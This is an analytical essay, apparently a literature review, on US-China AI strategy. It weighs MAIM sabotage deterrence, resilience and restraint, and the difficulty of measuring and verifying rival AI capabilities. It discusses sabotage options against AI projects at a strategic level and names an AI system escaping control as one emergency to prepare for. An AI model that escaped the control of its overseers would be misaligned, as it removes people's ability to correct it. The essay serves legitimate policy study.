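The first premise is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, by which Delaney means that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. China has good spies and would probably notice a recursion that took months. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, and others might trust China's nuclear weapons to protect it. Wildeford and Delaney add that China could stay close behind by stealing American models. Delaney puts the chance that this premise holds at about 70%.

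If it does, China must also be willing to act. Delaney counts this second premise as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and puts the probability of that at about 60%. China could hack data centres, hire American criminals to cut cables, assassinate researchers or fire missiles. The most extreme option would be to explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that could wreck electronics across the country.

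The US could try to remove China's motive for sabotage by promising not to use its lead against China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem. The leading country signals restraint, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and then chooses whether to exploit it. A promise that the leader could break without consequence gives the rival little reassurance, because a leader that planned to exploit its advantage would make the same promise. Delaney suggests that the US could train its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a model without this rule. American leaders might not want to limit themselves so strictly.

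Fear of war gives China a strong reason not to sabotage American AI. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Missile strikes would be even riskier because, according to Delaney, China seems to have no long-range missile that the United States could be sure wasn't nuclear. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and think a country is more likely to take a similar risk if its rival's AI is clearly improving itself very quickly.

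The third premise, that the United States would back down, is also estimated to be about 60% likely. Most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and China might offer to slow its own AI development in return. But the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. It might also dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

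Delaney's overall estimate for the prediction is about 25%, the product of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The same figures imply a 42% chance that China carries out effective sabotage, and about a 17% chance that it does so and the United States doesn't back down. So for every three cases in which MAIM restrains the United States, there would be about two in which sabotage leads to a confrontation instead. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who finds sabotage plausible has to allow for the chance that the United States won't back down.

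### Too many targets

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was among the first critiques of the proposal. One of its objections, which Mazarr repeats, is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI depends on a small number of huge, poorly protected projects. A saboteur trying to stop one training run might need to disable only a few of them.

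Sabotage works better for delaying a rival's AI than for stopping it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers closely track a model during training and can go back to a saved copy if someone tampers with it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the strategy games Abecassis has taken part in, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed both sides down without stopping them.

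Iran is also a discouraging precedent for the defenders who cite it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain away its programme have not yet succeeded. China and the United States would be far harder to coerce than Iran, which has no nuclear weapons and couldn't keep Israeli aircraft out of its airspace.

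A simple calculation shows why the difference between delaying and stopping a project matters. Let V be what a government would gain from dominance, C what it would lose if sabotage ruined its attempt, and q the chance that sabotage succeeds. Compared with both countries holding back, racing is worth (1 − q) × V − q × C. The threat deters a government that weighs gains and losses this way only if

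q > V/(V + C).

If V is 100 and C is 20, sabotage needs more than an 83% chance of success to deter a rival. If V is 1,000, it needs more than 98%. Rehman and colleagues argue that C is small, because a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A saboteur could raise C by also threatening ports, power stations or military bases. With V at 100 and C at 400, anything above a 20% chance would be enough. But this would be deterrence by punishment, which the MIRI essay warns would be much more likely to lead to war.

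Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop a project. The racing country would have to spend money on protection, and threats aimed at recursion could push it towards safer methods. A delay could also matter a great deal when the lead is short. If the United States led by seven months and sabotage delayed it by six, China would almost catch up. But the United States would probably sabotage China's projects in return, which could restore the US lead while slowing both countries down.

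The objection therefore still holds against the claim that sabotage can reliably stop a determined superpower. A state can credibly threaten to delay a rival's AI, and delay might give researchers more time to make AI safe, but the threat is a weak deterrent against a government that expects to dominate the world if its AI project succeeds.

### When to attack, and whether there would be time

No single event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Wildeford and Delaney compare the problem to salami slicing, in which a country advances in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at recursion, for example when a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. But companies could hand research over to AI gradually. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues were arguing that AI coding agents were already so important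 in AI development that the early stages of such a process had begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold for retaliation. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no country has taken down the American power grid. Laws similarly rely on vague words such as "reasonable".

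They are right that a threat doesn't have to be precise, but the power grid example has two problems. A blackout is obvious, even if nobody knows what the response would be, whereas a foreign government might be unsure whether anything had happened in AI research. The example also supports the critics' view that the United States could deter sabotage, because if fear of nuclear retaliation protects American power stations from Chinese hackers, it may protect American data centres too.

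Inspections could help show what a rival was doing, but the MIRI essay argues that the reasoning is circular because governments are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that spying would be enough to start with, and that fear of sabotage would then give both sides a reason to accept inspections. This would resolve the circularity if spies could learn enough, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether they could.

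Even a well-informed attacker might strike too late. Mazarr argues that if a country reached superintelligence before its rival struck, it could block the attack. Abecassis worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it.

Faster progress weakens one objection and strengthens the other. A sudden recursion would give a rival a clear reason to attack but little time to do it. If progress were slow, the rival would have more time but no obvious moment to attack, and it might catch up instead. MAIM works best between these extremes, when a recursion is fast enough to frighten a rival and slow enough for it to stop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small, uneven steps. If so, the worry about a sudden finish largely disappears, but the lack of a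 clear threshold becomes a bigger problem.

Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Foreign governments can see a chip factory or a giant data centre much more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But the two countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and a threat to start a war over a new factory might be hard to believe.

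### A hair-trigger balance

The critics' most serious objection is that each government would watch the other with near-paranoid suspicion and be ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Rehman and colleagues call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". For instance, China might buy many chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake the purchase for an attempt to build superintelligence.

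Even a small risk of a mistaken attack would add up over time. Suppose each government reviewed its rival's AI programme once a month, and each review had an independent 0.5% chance of setting off a mistaken attack. Over five years, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 45%. At 0.05% per review, it would be about 6%. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments would need MAIM only for some years, until they could agree on something safer, but even that period could leave many chances for error.

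MAIM's proponents reply that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A government that feared its rival's AI would consider an attack anyway. Agreed warnings, inspections and a ladder of limited measures would at least give it options between doing nothing and starting a war. This is a good answer to critics who assume that no government would be tempted to attack without MAIM. It is also a good argument for communication and inspections, which would help even if neither country threatened sabotage.

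But an open threat of sabotage would create new dangers. Each country would have more reason to plant malicious software in the other's data centres before a crisis, and to use it before the other side found it. Each would also have more reason to hide and protect its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that heavy protection would confirm a country's hostile intentions, but a country might protect its data centres just because its rival had threatened to attack them. The rival could then mistake defence for preparation to dominate.

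Better protection would also remove the safest forms of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on missile attacks, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that someone who favours MAIM might support, because weaker security would let rivals see more and attack without missiles. But it would also make models easier to steal, which conflicts with the paper's goal of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. The hair-trigger objection therefore still applies to building up the threat of sabotage, but not to the talks and inspections that the paper also recommends.

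### Whether to encourage the threat

Delaney thinks that whether to encourage sabotage, even if it is likely, depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a long delay, and how much worse a future dominated by the United States would be than one shared with China. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone might accept some risk of war to slow it down, but would have much less reason to if they expected researchers to make it safe in time.

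The United States could also reject MAIM, hide and harden its AI projects, and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. This would preserve the chance of an American victory, but it would also give China more reason to attack before the protection was finished. Wildeford and Delaney, who describe this strategy, call it risky, though not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear agreements on what would trigger an attack and how far it would go.

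## Deterrence by resilience and restraint

MAIM depends on AI projects staying easy to sabotage. Some of its critics draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War, arguing that the nuclear balance became stable when both sides had weapons that would survive an attack. They want the United States to make its AI industry and its society much harder to cripple, and to convince China that it has no need to attack.

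### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls this alternative Resilient Equilibrium and gives it four parts. The United States and China would start by formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. They trust each other too little for these promises to be enough, but they could build on them, for instance by working together to stop terrorists from designing biological weapons with AI. The United States would also limit its use of new AI capabilities, so that it didn't seem intent on subjugating anyone.

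The second part is better intelligence about foreign AI programmes, accidents and misuse, including the ability to trace an attack to whoever launched it. The third is enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Unlike Amodei's plan, this doesn't require a lasting lead.

Mazarr puts most weight on the fourth part, resilience. AI developers would hide, disperse, duplicate and defend their systems. The rest of society would improve its cybersecurity, prepare to recover from disasters and practise running essential services with damaged equipment. The aim is something like a secure second strike, where the United States could still retaliate in many ways after an attack, so an attacker should never expect to avoid retaliation.

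This plan fits the gradual, uneven progress that Mazarr expects. Scientists have to test an AI's discoveries and factories have to make its inventions, so a better model might take years to produce a real advantage. Mazarr is more worried about a series of separate emergencies, such as an engineered disease, an AI-assisted attack on the power grid or an AI system that escapes control. Backup power and well-prepared hospitals would limit the damage from many of these, while bombing a rival's data centres would prevent few of them. The United States is far behind on such preparations. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of its critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

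### AGI Rideout

In nuclear planning, a country "rides out" an attack if it absorbs it before retaliating, instead of launching on warning. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to the arrival of AGI. They want the United States to protect its AI industry from attack and to quickly develop countermeasures to new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It isn't meant to win the race or slow it down.

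An unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes the plan in more detail. The United States would harden and disperse AI infrastructure, build in spare capacity and protect key staff. A new intelligence centre would look for dangerous military uses of AI, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up the development of countermeasures.

According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller think a sprint to AGI relies on too many assumptions. The United States has to reach AGI first, the benefits have to come quickly, rivals must not attack, the lead has to last, and society has to cope with the disruption. If each assumption had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

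The review doubts that Rideout would be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, since spare capacity costs money and takes engineers away from other work. It also argues that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves by criticising MAIM for assuming that spies could tell when a rival was close to AGI, while relying on spies in their own plan to spot dangerous uses of AI early. But dangerous uses can be easier to spot, because an army has to build and test a new interceptor or drone swarm, and satellites can often detect this. The objection is much stronger for cyber weapons, which can stay hidden until someone uses them.

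### Three ways to avert an attack

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that fear of a rival's AI isn't enough to start a war. Leaders also have to decide that attacking is a good idea. They might decide against it because the attack would probably fail (denial), because the victim would retaliate (punishment), or because they could accept the status quo (reassurance).

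A simple calculation shows how the three fit together. Let V be what China would lose if the United States used AI to subjugate it, and p the chance that this would happen if China did nothing. Let q be the chance that a preventive attack would stop it, and c the cost of the attack to China, including retaliation. Attacking makes sense only if

q × p × V > c.

Suppose V is 100, p is 0.5, c is 30 and the attack is certain to work. China then expects to avoid a loss of 50 at a cost of 30, so it attacks. Any one of the three approaches could change that:

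- Denial lowers q. If dispersed data centres cut the chance of success to 0.5, the attack saves China only 25.
- Punishment raises c. If retaliation doubles the cost to 60, the attack costs more than it saves.
- Reassurance lowers p. If China comes to think the chance of subjugation is only 0.25, the attack again saves 25.

Smaller changes to all three would also deter the attack. With q at 0.8, p at 0.4 and c at 35, the attack would save 32 but cost 35.

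Rideout relies mostly on deterrence by denial. Threatening punishment works well against a missile strike, but poorly against hacking or assassination if the attacker expects to stay anonymous. That is one reason Mazarr wants to be able to trace attacks. Reassurance could include openness about AI projects or an offer to share technology.

Mueller stresses that the values that matter are the ones leaders believe. China might see no reason to attack, because it could let American companies reach AGI first, steal their research and try to put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. But *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research finding that Chinese military writers who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

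### Why restraint is hard to prove

Reassuring China would be hardest if it thought the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two problems. Penalties that restrain a government today may have little effect on it once it is overwhelmingly powerful, and a government that is restrained now may not stay that way.

A government that breaks a public promise risks its reputation, but that risk wouldn't stop an American government that valued dominating China at 100 and its reputation at 10. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China.

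Gestures that require a sacrifice don't solve the problem. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 30 in a Chinese attack. The restrained government would give up as much as 30 to prevent the attack. The aggressive one would give up as much as 130, because it would also get its chance to dominate. It could therefore copy any gesture that a restrained government was willing to make.

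A change of government could undo even a sincere American commitment to restraint, and the United States holds a presidential election every four years. Suppose an attack on American AI was certain to work and would do China 30 units of harm, but would prevent the 100 units of harm that an aggressive United States would do. China would then have reason to attack if it thought the chance of the United States turning aggressive was above 30%.

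The paper finds more promise in deposits that the United States would lose if it broke its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, where the host could seize or destroy them, and use them remotely. This would restrain it only if the chips were worth more to it than dominance, and AI might make it so rich that losing them hardly mattered. It might also take the chips back by force, though it would then have to attack the host and China at the same time.

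The United States could also try to make its own aggression impossible. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or an automatic switch that cuts the power to its military data centres if it strikes first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar provision, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But both sides would have a motive to fool the sensors that trigger these systems, and according to the paper, the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

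Partial reassurance might still be enough, because China can't be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to subjugate China. If China gave each of these a 70% chance, assuming the previous ones were true, the combined chance would be 34%, just above the 30% threshold. Lowering only the last estimate to 60% would bring the combined chance to 29%.

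### What China could check

The signals that are easiest to check tend to be the ones that limit the United States least.

| Signal | What China could check | What it would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A promise not to attack or subjugate others | Whether American leaders keep repeating it | That later leaders will keep it |
| A law giving Congress more say over first strikes | The text, and whether presidents obey it | That a president won't find a way around it |
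| Rules telling AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | The published rules, and how public models behave | That secret military models follow them too |
| Chips held abroad | How many there are, and who controls the site | That the United States would miss them |
| Weapons that can't strike first | Very little without inspections | That nobody has removed the limits or built other weapons |

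A new law would be one of the better signals because it would be visible and slow to reverse. But presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without first getting approval from Congress. A 2014 bill to make presidents consult Congress covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might meet neither condition. Presidents can also limit what they tell Congress about covert operations.

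Rules for AI models are easy to publish, but anyone with access to a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. China would also have to know that there were no secret models, which is much harder to verify.

China could learn some of this by spying. Delaney thinks American AI projects probably won't be secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. Better cybersecurity, which Mazarr wants, would make the United States harder to attack, but it would also limit what China could learn this way. Mazarr does propose openness about American policy, but China would learn less from a policy statement than from seeing inside the laboratories.

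### If AI research speeds up sharply

Mazarr accepts that the situation could change if one country reached a single, profound threshold. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a stalemate would become a race if the first country to reach AGI gained a huge advantage. Each government would then have a reason to launch an unsafe system before its rival did. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* makes a related objection to Rideout, that a country might survive the transition but end up hopelessly behind.

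Parity between the US and China would be the first part of Resilient Equilibrium to fail, because a lead of months could quickly grow into one of years. China would also have more to fear, and so more reason to attack. In the earlier example, dispersed data centres deterred China because an attack would prevent a loss of only 25 and cause one of 30. If V rose from 100 to 300, the same attack would prevent a loss of 75, so China would gain by attacking.

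Mazarr answers that promises, good intelligence and resilience would act as the strategy's "shock absorbers", giving both governments reasons to wait even if a moment felt like the brink. The delay between inventing a weapon and deploying it would also help. Mueller expects armies and economies to take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely, and Rideout's countermeasures are meant for this period. But a country far behind would have to design them without comparable AI, and it might have very little time to prepare for new cyber weapons.

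The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons depends less on keeping up in AI. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive a large AI lead, the lagging country could still deter an invasion. But if Pimpale is right that AI could make a disarming strike affordable, resilience might only delay the loss of deterrence.

### Protection that might look like preparation

The *Analytical Evaluation Report* also warns that China could see hardened infrastructure as preparation for a technological monopoly or a war. Cold War missile silos were reassuring because they protected each side's ability to retaliate without letting either side escape retaliation. A hardened data centre, however, might protect the project that the rival fears most.

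China's reaction would probably depend on what the United States protected. Better defences for hospitals, power stations and military communications would help the country survive an attack without giving it much new power over China. Burying the largest AI training centres would alarm China much more, especially if the United States also claimed that it was about to win the race. But even ordinary resilience isn't neutral. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that modest advantages in resilience could grow into decisive competitive ones.

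Mazarr would combine protection with promises and visible restraint, to give China some evidence that US intentions are defensive. But signals of restraint can cause alarm. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests more oversight of secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, and acknowledges that this could make rivals think such weapons were coming. It argues that the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the new rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

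*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, takes the opposite approach. In its scenario, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the others' computing power. This would avoid the suspicion that hardening creates, but it would leave AI projects vulnerable to a mistaken attack.

### Promises in a crisis

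A promise not to attack AI projects would be hardest to keep during a war over something else. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to pressure its government or weaken its economy. Some Americans already favour attacking in peacetime. A former Obama administration official has called for bombing Chinese data centres to stop China from developing AGI, according to Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

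The history of poison gas suggests that such promises last longer when the victim can retaliate. Britain and Germany had both ratified a ban on using gas and had large stocks of it in the Second World War, but neither used it on the other's troops. The political scientist James Morrow, whom Fearon cites, emphasises mutual deterrence as the reason. Italy had ratified the same ban but used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which had no gas to use in return.

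Mazarr doesn't expect promises to work alone either. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests regular talks, where each government could repeat its assurances and notice if the other had stopped believing them. In a crisis, though, a government planning an attack would also want to sound reassuring. Its rival would be safer relying on dispersed systems and forces that could still retaliate.

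## Whether the AI balance could be measured and verified

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit missile launchers because each could count the other's by satellite. A stable balance in AI would also require each government to know roughly how its capabilities compared with the other's. Kreps's hope for a calm run-up to AGI and Mazarr's plan for mutual restraint both depend on this. Several things can be counted in AI, but the apparent balance depends on which one is counted.

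### What a planner could count

One way to start measuring the balance is to compare the two countries' models. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When Amazon released an open-weight model on 1 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI. Pimpale and Mallaby estimate China's overall lag at seven or eight months.

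The American lead in computing power is probably larger. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%, but the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total. Export controls are meant to preserve this gap. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent, who has an interest in saying that the controls work, added that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind".

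Chinese companies, above all DJI, make most of the world's civilian drones and many of the parts in other countries' drones. The Pentagon said in late 2025 that it wanted hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. By comparison, Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024. China doesn't publish its military output, so its civilian factories may be a better guide to what it could produce in a long war.

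The two countries are closer in skilled people. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Three years earlier, the figures were 59% and 11%. These numbers are old, and they matter less as AI takes over more of the research.

Military adoption is the hardest to measure, although it matters most in a war. The Pentagon is trying to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all its forces through a programme called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, with AI sorting the incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide the programme's investments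 and measure its progress. If the Pentagon needs a better way to measure its own progress, Chinese analysts will struggle to measure it from outside. American analysts have similar trouble with China. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that mentioned DeepSeek's models, but analysts can't tell from a request to buy a system whether the system works.

The United States appears to lead in models and computing power, and China in drones, but nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. An American planner who expects computing power to decide a war could conclude from these figures that the United States is comfortably ahead, while a Chinese planner who expects a long war of attrition could conclude that China is. Accurate counting wouldn't prevent the mutual optimism that worries Amodei, because the two governments could agree on every number and still disagree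 about who would win. Even the wider military balance, which includes ships and aircraft that satellites can photograph, takes judgement to assess. Brookings' *Who holds the advantage?* (2026) offers three experts' perspectives on it rather than a single score.

### What the numbers miss

A country's public models are an unreliable measure of its AI capabilities. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than the ones they had released. A Chinese analyst who tested only public models would underestimate the American lead. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so an American analyst could underestimate China's capabilities in the same way.

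The speed of progress is also hard to see. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic and published an assessment in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

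A doubling of speed matters a great deal to a rival trying to estimate the gap. Suppose an American company is seven months ahead of its Chinese competitor. If both continue at the same pace, the American company will still be seven months ahead after a year. If it doubles its pace and its competitor does not, it will be ahead by 19 months' worth of progress at the old pace.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Although METR had the company's cooperation, it couldn't show the public why it had reached its conclusion. A foreign government would have even more trouble getting such evidence, because it is one of the competitors Anthropic wants to keep from benefiting.

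Smuggling also makes Chinese computing power harder to estimate. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, which a count of chips inside China would miss. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals in November, AsiaOne reported.

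Even a perfect count of chips and models would leave out much of what makes an army effective. A model that does well on a coding test might still fail to recognise a missile launcher under a new kind of camouflage. Its usefulness would also depend on secret training images, radio links that survive jamming, and officers who know when to distrust it. Two armies with the same model could get very different results.

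These errors multiply. Suppose an analyst estimates a rival's strength in military AI by multiplying four numbers: how many chips it has, how efficiently its software uses them, what share its armed forces can use, and how much its forces gain from them. If each number could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the combined error is typically a factor of about 2.3. A rival that looks equal could easily be less than half as strong, or more than twice as strong. If all four errors are in the same direction, the factor is about five.

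### Watching a rival's laboratories

MAIM requires each government only to notice when its rival makes a dangerous bid for superintelligence, not to measure the whole AI balance. In an AI Frontiers essay on MAIM's observability problem, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either government could reliably detect even such a bid.

Arnold thinks MAIM's proponents rely too much on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data matter too, and satellites can't photograph them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than comparable American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, and analysts who had only counted chips would have had little reason to expect it.

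A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report and interpret it. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites, so there are many places to watch. Arnold expects spying to be easier for China, because American companies have poor security and Chinese ones have close ties to a government that watches its citizens closely. But leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, which gives the United States one advantage.

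A foreign spy who learns how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough may also learn how to copy it, so the target can't tell whether the spy is monitoring the balance or trying to change it. Governments might also spread false information to appear further behind than they are, because a country that seems weak is less likely to provoke sabotage.

A government might miss a real bid for dominance or see one that doesn't exist. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones if secret sprints to superintelligence are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival has started one, and that intelligence agencies would detect 90% of real sprints but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. An alarm would then have only about a 27% chance of being real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise this to about 65%, which is still weak grounds for bombing a data centre.

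MAIM's defenders think that enormous sites, poor security and a recursion lasting months or years would let spies see enough, though they don't claim that observation would be perfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests that AI could help with verification later, when development might need less computing power and fewer large sites. Arnold replies that such tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

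The defenders' answer is reasonable for an all-out effort to build superintelligence, which would be hard to hide completely, but much weaker for ordinary military AI. A program that finds missile launchers in satellite images can run on a small fraction of the chips needed to train a leading model, and an improved version would look the same to outside observers. A government might therefore have adequate warning of the most extreme danger but know little about the balance it would face in a war next month.

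### Why inspections reveal too much

When spying isn't enough, governments can invite each other's inspectors in. This worked for some nuclear weapons because inspectors had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts built a detector that let inspectors tell the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off, without dismantling them.

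Nobody has an equivalent detector for AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a model do, but Fujimoto and Benz think the field's methods are not yet mature enough to settle a dispute between governments that distrust each other. AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons, which evolved over decades, so a system could become outdated before diplomats had finished negotiating about it.

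In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think, more generally, that whether arms control can work depends on how easily an inspector can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely the technology has spread through a country's economy and armed forces.

Warships are easy to distinguish from cargo ships, so a rival can count them without coming aboard. Civilian and military nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear work takes place in a small number of specialised facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, can inspect a power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft.

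AI is hard to verify because the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or supplies for an army, and because businesses and armed forces both use it for many other tasks. To be sure that a system had no forbidden military use, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners used it. They could then copy commercial secrets or find weaknesses in the country's weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much. They therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

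METR's redacted assessment is a small commercial example of the same dilemma, because the evidence that would have best supported its conclusion was also the most useful to competitors. Military secrets would make the problem worse.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to move other weapons into the dead zone. A warship without a crew doesn't need cabins or life support, so a navy could disguise it as a cargo ship. Civilian drones can also switch to military use quickly. Armed forces used commercial drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and new software might eventually let an army convert a fleet of farm drones in hours.

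### A cartel to mark military AI

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that governments can limit AI itself, so they want to make its military uses easier to recognise. They point out that such differences have sometimes resulted from people's choices. In the 1960s the superpowers at first deployed their long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. The military then put its missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack. Civilian agencies kept launching large liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground, because they cared more about carrying heavy loads. By the 1970s observers could easily tell the two apart, although nobody had separated them for the sake of arms control.

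Vaynman and Volpe think a small "cartel" of leading countries and companies could deliberately do something similar for AI. Its members might put a cryptographic watermark in every military system, run military AI on special chips, or keep it on networks not connected to civilian ones. They might also require military systems to record their reasoning in a form people could follow. Regular audits would check that the marks were present and working. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the same rules to buy advanced military AI from its members.

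The proposed model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and put stricter conditions on outsiders. Companies might join a similar group for AI for commercial reasons. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments will be large buyers of AI and could refuse to buy from companies that broke the rules.

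But inspectors can't use marks on declared systems to find undeclared ones. China could watermark 1,000 targeting programs, let American inspectors check them all, and keep one unmarked program on a secret network. Nuclear inspectors face this problem too, but a secret enrichment plant needs buildings, equipment and uranium, all of which inspectors can detect. A secret copy of a program needs much less. The cartel might make military AI more visible, but neither side would know whether it had seen the most important part.

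Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that members would be tempted to cheat, but say the temptation would be small enough if being first to AGI gave nobody a massive advantage, any secret lead was brief and brought only limited benefits, and the rules didn't expose sensitive company information. They think these conditions are plausible because they expect the leading countries to reach major milestones at about the same time, and commercial companies to keep publicising their breakthroughs.

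The second expectation looks weaker after the reports about Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies still announce their products, but apparently not everything they have built. The conditions also mean the cartel would work best when the two countries were already close in capability and neither could gain much by cheating. It could help preserve parity but do little to create it. If a secret breakthrough might give one side a decisive strategic advantage, neither government could safely rely on the marks.

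### Chips with built-in guarantees

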